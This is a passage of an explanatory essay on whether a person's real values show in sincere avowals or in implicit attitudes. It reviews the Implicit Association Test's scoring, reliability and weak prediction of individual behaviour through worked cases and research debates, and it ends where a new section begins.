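# Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Avowals and a Person's Real Values

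## Two kinds of evidence about what a person values

People tell one another what they value, and they also show it, or seem to, in their reactions and habits. The two usually agree, but sometimes a person sincerely declares a value, such as treating all races equally or eating healthily, while her quick reactions and settled habits conflict with it. Psychologists have built tests to measure such conflicts, and philosophers dispute what such a person believes and which of her attitudes are really hers. The designers of AI assistants now face a practical version of the problem, because an assistant receives a user's instructions and can often also see what the user does.

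The phenomenon is fairly common. In *The Psychology of Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson describes a roommate who expresses utter disdain for a restaurant chain but eats lunch there nearly every day. Two invented cases show more of why the phenomenon matters.

Maya, a hiring manager, tells an AI assistant that race must not affect how she rates applicants, and she means it. Yet her draft ratings are lower for Black applicants than for white applicants with equal records. Tom says he is committed to eating less sugar, but he orders sweets most nights. An important difference is that Tom can hardly fail to notice his orders, whereas Maya sees one file at a time. Any single rating may not look wrong to her, so the gap appears only when someone compares the files.

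Maya's instruction expresses an avowal, a sincere first-person statement of what one believes, wants or values, so a manager who recites company policy to please a lawyer is not making an avowal. An explicit attitude is the evaluation a person reports when asked directly, for example in a survey. An implicit attitude is an evaluation that researchers infer from her automatic responses. "Attitude" here has its psychological sense of a liking or disliking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) points out that philosophers use the word for states such as the belief that it is raining.

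The term "automatic" comes from the cognitive psychology of the 1970s, which distinguished controlled processing, which is voluntary and takes up attention, from automatic processing, which runs without attention and is hard to suppress. Automatic behavior results from the second kind of processing. Examples are flinching, speaking in a cooler tone and reaching for a biscuit without thinking. Neither Maya's ratings nor Tom's orders are entirely automatic. Maya reads a file, thinks and types a number, and Tom opens a menu and chooses. Any automatic influence would come earlier, in a slightly worse first impression or a craving at nine in the evening. An implicit attitude would therefore affect their conduct only indirectly, and other causes could produce the same conduct.

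### How the idea of implicit attitudes arose

For decades psychologists measured attitudes by asking people about them. Kurdi and Banaji (2022), in *Implicit social cognition*, recall a 1933 study in which Princeton undergraduates picked traits for ethnic groups from a list and showed no unease about calling one group lazy and another sly. By the middle of the century such open answers were becoming less common, and researchers started to doubt that self-reports on sensitive subjects were valid. Other branches of psychology supplied an alternative to self-reports. Studies of response times found that people react faster to the word "nurse" after "doctor" than after "bread", which suggested that speed could reveal how closely the mind links two ideas. Studies of memory found that past experience can shape behavior without being recalled. Two amnesic patients, for example, learned to shut their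 eyes at a tone that preceded a puff of air and kept the habit overnight, but could not say what the apparatus was for. In the 1980s social psychologists applied both ideas to race and gender. Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, then gave the field its name and defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that affect how favorably a person feels, thinks or acts toward someone or something. They named hiring and personnel evaluation among the settings where such effects would matter. The Implicit Association Test, or IAT, followed three years later. It compares how fast people sort items when two categories share a response key with how fast they sort them when the pairing changes. The 1995 definition more or less stipulates that implicit attitudes are unconscious, and later researchers have disputed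 that part.

### Valuing, wanting and believing good

Valuing something is more than wanting it, since a person can have a strong craving that they would gladly lose. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975), the classic source for this distinction, concerns agents whose own motivation keeps them from what they most value. If Tom's avowal is accurate, he is such an agent, because he wants the sweets but they get in the way of something he values.

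Tom places his order on purpose, but this reveals little about what he values, even if people do intentionally only what they regard as desirable in itself or for its results. He can think that sweets taste good and still think that he would do better without them. Velleman mocks the assumption itself in *The Guise of the Good*, where he calls the agent it describes "a square".

Believing that something is good is different again. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, borrows an example from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir: a person can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable and have no emotional investment in them. There need be nothing irrational in this. One can judge any number of things worthwhile, but time and feeling run out. Samuel Scheffler, whose account of valuing Kubala starts from, accordingly asks for four things:

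- a belief that the thing is good or worthy,
- a susceptibility to various emotions about it,
- a disposition to experience those emotions as appropriate,
- a disposition to treat facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

Kubala thinks a person can also value something without believing it is valuable. In his example, Rafael regards professional sport as a waste of time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, starts watching the matches in pubs, suffers when Germany loses and feels no shame about it. He still says no when asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit, but Kubala interprets him as valuing football anyway.

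Scheffler's list allows a more precise description of Tom's case than "he says one thing and does another". If Tom regrets the empty box, thinks the regret is deserved, and treats sugar as a reason not to buy something when he shops on Saturday, even if he forgets it at night, then he meets much of the standard for valuing a healthier diet but acts badly on it. If he feels nothing and never weighs the matter, he merely believes that less sugar would be good, as many people believe it would be good to learn Latin.

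Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good*, doubts that these distinctions go deep. He argues that desiring a thing, valuing it and believing it valuable involve almost the same dispositions to act, feel and judge. His example is Ethan, a nineteen-year-old neighbor who had an expensive new pickup truck and said he could not afford a four-year college. If Ethan generally lives that way, roughly the same facts make it true that he wanted the truck more than college, valued it more and believed it more important. When someone craves a cupcake but thinks it would be bad to eat it, Schwitzgebel finds it just as accurate to say that she really wants not to eat it and is fighting an impulse.

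A reader of the post objected that he would believe it better for two unknown children to survive drowning than for his own daughter to, yet would still prefer his daughter's rescue, and that this would not make him psychologically unusual. Schwitzgebel conceded this for "better" in an impartial sense, but thought the word also has a more personal sense, on which the objection has less force. The concession matters for Maya because she avows a standard of impartiality. Schwitzgebel also allows that the attitudes can diverge when intellect and impulse conflict, as they do in Tom. So the distinctions are worth keeping for divided people, whether or not they are for the undivided majority.

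On any of these accounts, a person's values are facts about her psychology. Whether the things she values are good is a separate question, which belongs to the field that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) calls axiology.

### Three questions in one phrase

The phrase "real values" mixes three separate questions. The first is what is true of Maya's or Tom's mind. The second is whether words or conduct are better evidence of that. The third is whose word a helper should go by when acting on the person's behalf.

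Even complete evidence about a person would not settle what kind of state valuing is. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, illustrate this with Barak, a devoted partner who sinks into depression. He stops responding to the ups and downs of his partner Abby's life, no longer gives her needs any weight, and makes no effort to resolve tensions between them. When asked, he sincerely says that he values the relationship. According to what Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, valuing consists in having enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate, so Barak no longer values the relationship. According to the layer-account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable and normally causes those dispositions. On the same facts, Barak may still be in that state, and his sincere assertion is good evidence that he is.

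Two observers could likewise have every rating Maya ever gave and every remark she ever made, and still disagree about whether she values racial equality, because one takes her conduct to be part of the valuing and the other takes it to be a symptom. Jahn and Beck do not choose between these views. They suspect that the choice depends on whether people want the concept to explain behavior by its inner causes, or to know what to expect of one another and to prompt self-examination. They also note that someone who adopts the surface-account because she prizes self-examination may examine herself and find that she only says she prizes it.

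A view about what valuing is also doesn't settle what the best evidence of it is. Craciun (2024), in *What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?*, compares valuing with pain. Behavior may be the only way to tell that another person is in pain, but pain does not consist in behavior. Similarly, if Tom's valuing is an inner state of the kind the layer-account describes, either his words at breakfast or his orders at night could be the better sign of it. Tom himself is not the final judge of this. Craciun observes that bias, self-deception and the wish to keep up a certain self-image can distort people's knowledge of what they value, and that others may be better placed to know it. Tooming and Miyazono (2023) think the difficulty arises because people need evidence about their own emotional reactions, including future ones, which they predict poorly. Craciun attributes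 it more to mistaken theories of what valuing involves. On either explanation, Tom's wife might know something about his commitment to eating less sugar that Tom does not.

The question of guidance depends least on the other two. Suppose psychologists proved that Maya has a negative automatic evaluation of Black applicants, and a philosopher showed that this evaluation is part of what she really values. An assistant helping with her ratings still should not lower the scores to match. She told it not to, and the applicants have a claim to fair treatment whatever her attitudes or values. We also cannot infer her values from the fact that the assistant should follow her instruction, since it should follow the same instruction from an insincere manager.

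No third party has a comparable claim in Tom's case, but what he really values still does not settle how an app or assistant should respond to him. Even if he really does value eating less sugar, that does not mean a delivery app should refuse his order, because it is his supper and his decision. And even if he does not really value it, a request he made last week for his assistant to stop showing him desserts may still bind the assistant until he withdraws it.

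### The pull of each kind of evidence

When people avow an attitude, others normally presume that they are right about their own minds. On one view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes, anyone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood how such talk works. Richard Moran, in a passage reproduced in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), holds that a person can declare his belief with an authority that no observer's description of him has. He explains this authority in terms of reasons. If someone asks Maya whether she believes that race should affect ratings, she answers by considering whether race *should* affect ratings, not by studying herself for clues. Her avowal therefore rests on reasons, and a good argument can change it. Argument changes first impressions much less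 reliably, although Johnson notes that rational intervention does sometimes change scores on indirect measures (tests that infer an attitude from how someone performs a task).

An avowal also exposes the speaker to criticism. Akeel Bilgrami describes commitments as states we are prepared to criticize ourselves for not living up to, and Victoria McGeer argues that people who ascribe an attitude to themselves take on an obligation to act accordingly. Tom's orders count as lapses only because they fall short of a standard he has set.

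A well-known 1977 finding by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenges all this. In one of their studies, people chose among identical products, apparently based on position, but explained their choice by the product's quality. Wilson later limited the conclusion to the unconscious causes of choices, so it does not call into question people's access to their conscious states. Maya may therefore be a reliable source on the principle she holds but not on why a particular applicant got a six.

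Automatic reactions appeal to people for nearly the opposite reason, that they are harder to fake. Between 2004 and 2016, over 1.3 million white Americans compared their feelings about white and Black people on a public research website. Kurdi and Banaji report that 58 percent said they were neutral when asked directly. On the IAT, 73 percent showed a preference for their own group, as did 69 percent of those who had reported no such preference. The visitors were volunteers, so the percentages do not describe the country, but the gap is wide. According to one line of theory in psychology, automatically activated attitudes guide what people do when they lack the motive or time to deliberate, so one might well call those their "true" attitudes.

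But resistance to faking is a weaker reason to rely on automatic reactions than it seems. Greenwald and Banaji give two reasons for using indirect measures. The usual one is that people who know what a researcher is looking for may change their answers to look better. The other, which Greenwald and Banaji consider essential to their own subject, is that people cannot report what they cannot discover by introspection. Only the first reason concerns pretence, and Banaji does not think that pretence explains the gap. In Harvard Magazine's *Stealthy Attitudes* (2002), she insisted that people who call their attitude neutral "truly believe" that it is. If Banaji is right, the difficulty of faking a reaction gives us little reason to doubt what Maya says, since she is sincere. Maya could still learn something about herself from an automatic reaction, provided that the tests measure such reactions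 well.

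## How the Implicit Association Test works and what its scores predict

Whether Maya could learn anything about herself from an automatic reaction depends on how well psychologists can measure one. They most often use the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl et al., 2021), which serves as something like a manual for the test, reports that the IAT had appeared in more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles by 2021.

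### Seven blocks and one score

Suppose Maya takes the race version. Faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and her only job is to sort each into its category by pressing a left or a right key. Nobody asks for her opinion of anyone. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) describe the usual sequence, in which the keys change their meaning along the way:

| Block | Trials | One key | Other key |
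|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 2 | 20 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 and 4 | 60 | White faces, good words | Black faces, bad words |
| 5 | 20 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 and 7 | 60 | Black faces, good words | White faces, bad words |

In the combined blocks, faces and words alternate, so Maya has to keep two sorting rules in mind at once. Researchers usually give half the participants the two pairings in the opposite order. The test is based on the idea that if Maya associates white people with good things more closely than she associates Black people with good things, she will sort faster when white faces and good words share a key than when they have different keys.

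Her score, D, is the difference between her mean response times in the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of her response times across both. Say she averages 900 milliseconds when Black faces share a key with good words, and 750 when white faces do. If the standard deviation is 300 milliseconds, then

D = (900 − 750) / 300 = 0.5.

Researchers read a positive score as an automatic preference for white people and a negative one as a preference for Black people. Schnabel (2008) explains that dividing by each person's own standard deviation makes the score less sensitive to the person's general speed. Someone who took twice as long as Maya on every response, with means of 1,800 and 1,500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 600, would have twice her raw gap but the same D. The formula also keeps D between −2 and 2, because a gap between the pairings widens the overall spread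 of times. D would reach either limit only if all the times within each pairing were identical.

The scoring program calculates one D from blocks 3 and 6 and another from blocks 4 and 7, then averages them. It drops any response slower than ten seconds, and it excludes anyone who answers more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since such people are hitting keys without looking. People who make many mistakes stay in, provided they are trying.

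Psychologists disagree about whether a D of zero means no preference, as the usual scoring assumes. Hart Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the neutral point on the race test lies about half a standard deviation above zero, which would mean that scoring from zero overstates the share of people with a pro-white preference by about 30 percent. Greenwald and colleagues answer with a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) of 36 studies and 9,808 people. It tested a theory about how a person's associations fit together. The theory's predictions should hold only if zero is neutral, and they held almost exactly. This is evidence for a neutral zero only to the extent that the theory is right. The choice of neutral point affects percentages, such as the 73 percent of white American volunteers who showed a preference for their own group, but not correlations between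 scores and behavior.

People can also be slow for reasons unrelated to liking. They sort members of an unfamiliar category slowly, for example, which the test then registers as dislike. The first IAT a person takes tends to give a more extreme score than later ones. The score might also reflect knowledge of what a culture associates with a group rather than the test-taker's own attitude, but settling that question requires a different kind of evidence. Greenwald and colleagues now recommend using "implicit" to mean only that a measure is indirect, which drops the 1995 definition's claim of hidden content.

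### How steady the scores are

A test's reliability can mean its internal consistency or its test–retest reliability. Internal consistency is the degree to which different parts of the test agree on a single occasion, for example whether Maya's odd-numbered trials give the same result as her even-numbered ones. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between the scores that the same people get on two occasions. For the IAT, Greenwald and colleagues report an average internal consistency of .80 from 257 studies and an average test–retest correlation of .50 from 58. They interpret this to mean that about 80 percent of the variation in scores on a given day is systematic, but only 50 percent reflects something that lasts. The other 30 percent would then be systematic but temporary, depending on the day or the situation.

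With a test-retest correlation of .50, a person's score can change considerably between tests. If someone scores one standard deviation above average, the best prediction of her next score is half a standard deviation above average. Actual scores will scatter around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87, so she would have to score 0.5/0.87 = 0.58 of these standard deviations below it to fall below average. If scores follow a normal curve, the chance of that is roughly 28 percent. A bathroom scale that moved people from the heavier to the lighter half of the population this often would be considered unreliable. A below-average score on the race test isn't necessarily below zero, however, because the average white American scores well above zero.

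Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, who defend the research in *Understanding Implicit Bias*, acknowledge that indirect measures fluctuate more than the matching self-reports, and that scores on indirect measures of racial attitudes are especially unstable. But Jost (2019) points out in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT* that the IAT has higher retest reliability than other commonly used response-time measures.

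Greenwald and colleagues conclude that a single IAT cannot diagnose an individual, and their conclusion carries some weight because Greenwald invented the test. They recommend averaging repeated measurements, as doctors do with blood pressure. In one dataset, the average of eight IATs taken over two years had a retest reliability of .89. The usual formula for averaging repeated tests gives the same figure if a single test has a reliability of 0.5: 8 × 0.5 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 0.89. At that level, the chance that our high scorer falls below average next time drops to under 3 percent. However, hardly anyone takes the test eight times, and averaging might work less well for race, since the dataset concerned associations with alcohol.

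A retest correlation describes a whole sample, and it does not tell Maya how far to trust her own 0.5. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, addressed her question directly. They used data from Project Implicit, the website where anyone can take the test, including 6,902 completed IATs on race, politics and self-esteem. For each person they had a computer draw 2,000 random samples from that person's own responses and score every sample, which shows how much the result depends on the particular trials that person happened to get. The table gives the resulting 95 percent intervals for race scores at the cut-offs the website once used to label people:

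| D score | Website's former label | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 0.15 | Weak bias | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | Moderate bias | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | Strong bias | 0.36 to 0.94 |

A visitor with a score of zero might have a moderate bias in either direction. Maya's 0.5 would come with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so she could conclude that she showed some bias on that day's test, but not whether it was weak or strong. If anything, these intervals are too narrow, because resampling one sitting captures the noise within it but not how Maya's score might differ on another day. The IAT was still the most precise of the six indirect measures that Cummins and Hussey compared. The website has since replaced its labels with more cautious feedback, a change they welcome.

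Elder and colleagues examined which parts of IAT performance are stable over time. They used six datasets, covering 2,036 people who took the race IAT twice, at intervals from a few minutes to two years. They then fitted two mathematical models that treat each right or wrong answer as the result of several processes. In one model, an association between "Black" and "bad" may come to mind, the person may or may not work out the correct key, and if the two conflict, she may or may not overcome the association. The processes involved in answering correctly were fairly stable, but the associations were not. The most stable thing in these data was therefore how good people are at the task, which is not what the test is meant to measure. However, the models use errors, while D depends mostly on speed. Elder and colleagues also leave open whether the associations change with context or are stable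 but poorly measured.

### Whether scores predict discrimination

Researchers have compared IAT scores with how far people sit from a Black stranger, how they divide money between groups, and whom they invite to a job interview. They express the result as a correlation, r. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in behavior that goes along with variation in scores.

The earliest large review is *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), by Greenwald and three colleagues, which pooled 122 research reports on topics from consumer choices to race. IAT scores predicted behavior, judgments and physiological reactions with an average r of .274, or about 8 percent of the variation. If scores and behavior both follow a normal curve, this correlation means that about 59 of 100 people with above-average IAT scores would also be above average in the behavior, compared with 50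 if the test had no predictive value. Self-reports did better overall, with an average r of .361, or 13 percent of the variation, but the IAT predicted significantly better than self-reports in 32 samples that dealt with behavior between Black and white people. Greenwald and his colleagues suggested that this was because people shade their answers on sensitive subjects.

That reversal was the strongest evidence for trusting Maya's reactions over her words, but it has not held up well. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues published a second meta-analysis, restricted to race and ethnicity. Brownstein and colleagues put the published estimates for indirect measures between .14 and .28, with Oswald's at the bottom. They quote Oswald's conclusion that the IAT "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom", and no more than direct questions do. The two meta-analyses covered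 different topics and used different inclusion rules and statistics, so they don't plainly contradict each other. But anyone who cites .274 for racial discrimination is using a figure that also includes studies of brand preferences.

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2019), by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues including Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, drew on far more data: 217 research reports and 36,071 participants, on gender, age, sexuality and illness as well as race. After controlling for self-reports, a difference of one standard deviation in IAT scores was associated with a difference of 0.14 standard deviations in behavior. The figure for self-reports, controlling for IAT scores, was 0.11. Results varied enormously between studies. The mean correlation between IAT scores and behavior was .37 in 13 studies that set out to test that link, used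 a standard IAT with sharply opposed attributes, compared behavior toward two groups, and chose a behavior that closely matched the attitude. It was .02 in six studies that did poorly on these criteria.

The contrast makes sense, because some researchers had paired attitudes with behaviors that have little to do with them, such as implicit racial attitudes with tobacco use. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a specific attitude to recycling predicts recycling better than general concern for the environment does. Still, 13 studies are few out of more than 200, and Kurdi and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed had far too few participants. The figure of .37 is therefore better regarded as what a well-designed test might achieve than as how well a typical score predicts behavior. One of the design features is already in doubt. *A Comparative Investigation of the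 Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) analyzed data from over 100,000 people on 250 outcomes and found that a variant of the IAT with only one social category predicted better than the standard version.

Kurdi and colleagues also tested the theory that automatic attitudes guide behavior when people cannot or do not deliberate. If so, IAT scores should predict hard-to-control behavior, such as posture or eye contact, better than they predict considered decisions. They predicted both about equally. Greenwald and Banaji have proposed that automatic associations instead affect behavior by first shaping conscious judgment, which would fit this finding. It would also fit Maya's case, since she makes her ratings deliberately, even if her first impressions are automatic.

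To test whether whatever the IAT measures causes discrimination, researchers need to change people's scores and see whether their behavior changes too, because correlations cannot show causation. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants in which researchers tried to change scores, for example by repeatedly pairing a group with positive words or by giving people a goal to pursue. The scores changed, though often by less than 0.3 standard deviations, and some of that change may reflect a tendency to publish successes. Behavior barely changed, and the changes in scores did not lead to changes in behavior. Most of the studies used a single short session, so they provide little evidence about the effects of months of effort. But if Maya's employer had her do an exercise that lowered her IAT score,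 the employer would have no good reason to expect fairer ratings from her.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2026

By then, each camp could cite a meta-analysis. Some researchers from both later agreed to run an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which researchers who disagree settle the design in advance so that neither side can easily dismiss the outcome. Jordan Axt and colleagues published the result in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology in March 2026 as *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*.

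They tested 2,114 white Americans. Each participant completed several indirect measures, several questionnaires about racial attitudes and a set of established laboratory tasks that can reveal discrimination, such as deciding how far to trust a partner with money. To reduce the effect of measurement error, they used structural equation models, which estimate an underlying quantity, or latent variable, from what several imperfect measures have in common. They also ran a multiverse analysis, which repeats the calculation under many defensible sets of choices to check that the result doesn't depend on one of them.

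Self-reports explained about 45 percent of the variance in discriminatory behavior. The indirect measures correlated modestly with that behavior and explained about an additional 2.5 percent of the variance. They predicted behavior better among people who scored low on executive function (roughly, the ability to manage one's own attention and impulses) and on motivation to control prejudice, which gives some support to the idea that automatic reactions matter more when control is weak. This seems to conflict with Kurdi and colleagues, who found that the controllability of a behavior made no difference, but they compared kinds of behavior rather than people.

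The collaborators allow both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. The 2.5 percent contribution is real, so those who said the tests pick up something that questionnaires miss were right, but it is very small next to 45 percent. The larger number matters more for deciding whom to believe about Maya, because among these participants what people said about race was a much better guide to how they treated others than their test scores were. However, neither number measures how much one can predict from a single person's answers, because both concern latent variables and the individual behavioral tasks had weak internal reliability. The collaborators agree that the next step is to study organizations where people have to answer for their decisions, which are more like Maya's office than a money game is.

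Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and persistent critic of the IAT, thinks the model underlying these results has a flaw. He reanalyzed a 2025 version of the paper in *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, a post on his blog, Replication Index. The model estimates each person's implicit attitude from four tasks: the standard IAT, a single-category version with only Black faces, an evaluative priming task (in which a face flashes up before a word that people must judge good or bad) and the affect misattribution procedure (in which people rate an unfamiliar symbol just after seeing a face). Each task has a loading, which measures how closely it tracks the common factor; the loading squared is the share of the task's variance that the factor explains. Evaluative priming had a loading of about .08, which means less than 1 percent of its variance, and affect misattribution had one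 of .25, or about 6 percent. The "implicit attitude" in the model is therefore, in effect, whatever the two IATs share.

The two IATs could agree because they measure the same attitude, or just because they use the same procedure. In Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence*, Schimmack compares them to two thermometers left in direct sunlight, which agree more with each other than with a thermometer in the shade, even though the shaded one is right. The published model allows for overlap between the two main questionnaires for reasons unrelated to the attitude, but assumes there is no such overlap between the two IATs. When Schimmack instead assumed a single attitude behind all 12 measures, plus an extra overlap for three pairs of similar ones, the model fitted the data very well. In another version, which treated the IAT and affect misattribution as equally valid, the correlation between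 implicit and explicit attitudes rose from .41 to about .74.

Fit alone doesn't prove him right, because he added the extra overlaps after seeing where the data showed they would help, and nearly any model fits better when adjusted that way. Even the .74 has a margin of error from .56 to .92, which excludes a perfect correlation, so his own alternative leaves some room for a separate implicit attitude. His better evidence comes from raw correlations, without modeling. If the IAT measured racial bias better than affect misattribution does, it should predict discrimination better, but its correlations with the four behavioral tasks were .03, .14, .05 and .11, compared with .06, .19, .04 and .12 for affect misattribution.

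Axt and colleagues do not appear to have answered. Schimmack had an AI system write the replies posted under *Willful Incompetence* in the names of Greenwald, Banaji and Brian Nosek, a co-founder of Project Implicit, and he labels them as imitations. Earlier in the same dispute, Schimmack had estimated that at most 20 percent of the variance in race IAT scores reflects racial attitudes, as he recounts in Replication Index's *Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan, Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham* (2020). Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan, whose data he had used, responded by criticizing his models and producing a new one in which implicit racial bias seemed to add to prediction, according to Replication Index's *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2020). Their earlier analysis of 24,015 people and seven indirect measures had favored two constructs over one.

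The dispute is mostly about whether implicit attitudes are distinct from explicit ones. There is much less disagreement about prediction, since all parties find that indirect measures contribute little to it. The dispute still matters for understanding people whose words seem to conflict with their IAT scores. The closer the true correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes is to 1, the more of these apparent conflicts are measurement errors.

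### Anomalies, or what one should expect

The philosopher Edouard Machery believes results like these should have shaken the field long ago, and has warned against building "theoretical castles on such quicksand". In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research* (2021), he lists persistent problems with the measures' validity, reliability and predictive power, and with the evidence that what they measure causes anything.

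Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva (2022), in *How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical “anomalies”?*, reply that these are anomalies only for one influential theory, according to which each person has a stable, unconscious attitude alongside the conscious one, and the tests measure the unconscious one directly. They agree with Machery that the evidence does not support this theory. In the theories they prefer, an IAT response is a behavior, produced quickly and with little thought from whatever information is active in the mind at that moment, and people can be conscious of that information.

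This theory would explain low retest correlations, since different things will be on Maya's mind next month. A passing state would also produce high internal consistency with low stability. In one study that supports the theory, retest stability rose to the level expected of a lasting trait when the test showed its target pictures against the same meaningful background each time. On this account, people do respond differently from one another, but the differences hold within a type of situation and may not carry over to others.

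They apply the same idea to prediction, since a passing state should be a poor predictor of behavior that comes much later. Another theory is that automatic reactions matter most for spontaneous behavior. They claim that this holds up when researchers compare spontaneous and deliberate behavior within one study, but not in comparisons between studies. They think the pattern disappears between studies because researchers tend to measure a spontaneous act once and deliberate behavior several times, and a single observation is hard to predict. This is plausible, and experiments that predict the same behavior with and without a distracting mental task also support the theory. But the within-study results come largely from research that wasn't preregistered, as Machery objects. The reply that his own favorite findings have the same weakness is fair, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence.

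Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva also reject the inference from Forscher's meta-analysis. They argue that if an IAT response is itself behavior, it does not cause other behavior, but both may have a common cause. A procedure can change the score without changing that cause, just as coaching a student to guess well on multiple-choice exams can raise her mark without improving her chemistry. This seems logically sound, but it shows only that automatic associations could still cause discrimination. Evidence that they do has to come from elsewhere.

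Brownstein and colleagues argue that the size of the IAT's correlations with behavior should not be surprising. Liking hot dogs is a poor predictor of whether someone will eat one at a given moment, since the person may be full or on a diet, or it may be too early in the morning. SAT scores correlate at about .24 with first-year college grades, and IQ at .2 to .3 with income. These comparisons show that the IAT is not unusually bad for a psychological test, but not that it is a good way to find out about one person. Most people would likewise hesitate to predict how a student's first year will go from an SAT score.

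Machery was not persuaded. According to *Assessing the implicit bias research program* (2022), he thinks the field's theories have failed to answer four fundamental questions about its measures, and that this limits the measures' use in science and policy. The first question is what the tests measure. On any of the accounts of valuing in the previous section, what a person values is fairly settled. If Maya's IAT score moves around because it reflects what is active in her mind on a given afternoon, as the defenders suggest, that is a reason not to treat it as showing what she values, though they don't dwell on this consequence. At most, repeated scores from the same kind of setting would show how she tends to react there.

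### Asking people instead

Bertram Gawronski, the first author of that reply to Machery, has since gone further. Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, argue that researchers often choose indirect measures because of mistaken beliefs about the flaws of self-reports, and that self-reports are usually the better option. Corneille and Gawronski (2025), in *Reply to ‘Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs’*, count six supposed advantages of indirect measures that the evidence does not support and three clear advantages of self-reports.

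Among indirect measures of attitudes, only the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure meet the usual standard for internal consistency, a form of reliability, with values between .70 and .90. The rest cluster around .50. Corneille and Gawronski give these figures in a 2024 article, quoted in the Italian lecture slides *Self-report è Meglio delle Misure Implicite?* The psychologist David Moreau objected that a measure needs to be stable over time only if what it measures is stable, so it is unfair to mark the IAT down for instability if it tracks passing states. Corneille and Gawronski agree in principle, but they observe that researchers often want to predict later behavior, for which stability matters, and that questionnaires can measure passing states too. They know of no evidence that indirect measures capture such states better.

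None of this means that people's statements about their attitudes can be taken at face value. Corneille and Gawronski call for more sophisticated self-reports, including questionnaires built to match the indirect task they accompany, so that a difference in format alone can't explain a difference in results. They also limit their conclusion to the tests known as implicit measures, which don't include every task that uses response times. Questionnaires also differ from avowals. Maya's instruction to her assistant states a principle in one sentence, whereas a scale of racial attitudes contains many questions, some of which people may answer in ways that reveal their attitudes without realizing it. The 45 percent figure in the 2026 study is for questionnaires, and nobody has shown that a bare declaration of principle would do as well.

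### Groups and single persons

The findings so far concern differences between people, such as whether those who score higher behave worse. Sripada (2022), in *Whether implicit attitudes exist is one question*, warns that the IAT's failure to measure these differences doesn't show that implicit attitudes don't exist. He compares this to the Stroop task, in which people have to name the ink color of a word for a different color. Nearly everyone slows down when the word and the ink don't match, and psychologists have reproduced the effect for decades. But the size of one person's slowdown is a poor measure of anything about that person, because it changes from session to session and hardly correlates with other signs of self-control.

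The race IAT shows the same pattern. White Americans as a group are much slower when Black faces share a key with good words, by about as much as in the Stroop task, and the average effect reappears whenever researchers test the same people again. Sripada suspects that the association is so widespread, and so similar in strength from one person to the next, that there are few real differences to measure. Similarly, people respond faster to "nurse" after "doctor" because they share a language, and it would be odd to rank them by that effect. His inference from slow sorting to a negative association depends on ruling out other causes, such as greater familiarity with one group's faces, and he thinks the evidence mostly rules them out.

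Averaging also removes much of the random error. If the random error in one person's D is about ±0.33, the error in the average of 100 people is a tenth of that, ±0.03. Researchers can therefore use the test to establish facts about groups, even though it is far too imprecise for individuals. *Teachers' Implicit Attitudes Toward Students From Different Social Groups* pooled 34 studies and found that teachers' automatic responses favored students from non-marginalized groups by about half a standard deviation, though the results varied a lot between studies. Averaging does not remove errors that shift everyone's score in the same direction, so if the test's neutral point is wrong, a group's average will be wrong too.

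A reliable average does not guarantee new information, either. The same lecture slides quote Corneille and Gawronski as finding that when researchers average scores by region, implicit and self-reported attitudes correlate as highly as .94. Researchers who want to know which regions are more biased than others might therefore just as well ask people directly. The two kinds of measure can still give different levels of bias, as they did for the volunteers who reported no preference but showed one on the test.

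Suppose Maya's company tests all its hiring managers and finds an average D of 0.4. It would have good evidence that associations favoring white people are common among its managers, and a reason to look at how they treat applicants. It could not tell from the average which managers rate unfairly, or whether any do. Maya's score of 0.5 would add little, because it might be noticeably lower next month and people with her score differ widely in how they behave. Cummins and Hussey also stress that even a perfectly precise score would leave open what the test is measuring. Her rating files are much better evidence of what she does, and the company can compare them without a theory of her attitudes.

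## Whether people know their implicit attitudes, and whether these belong to them

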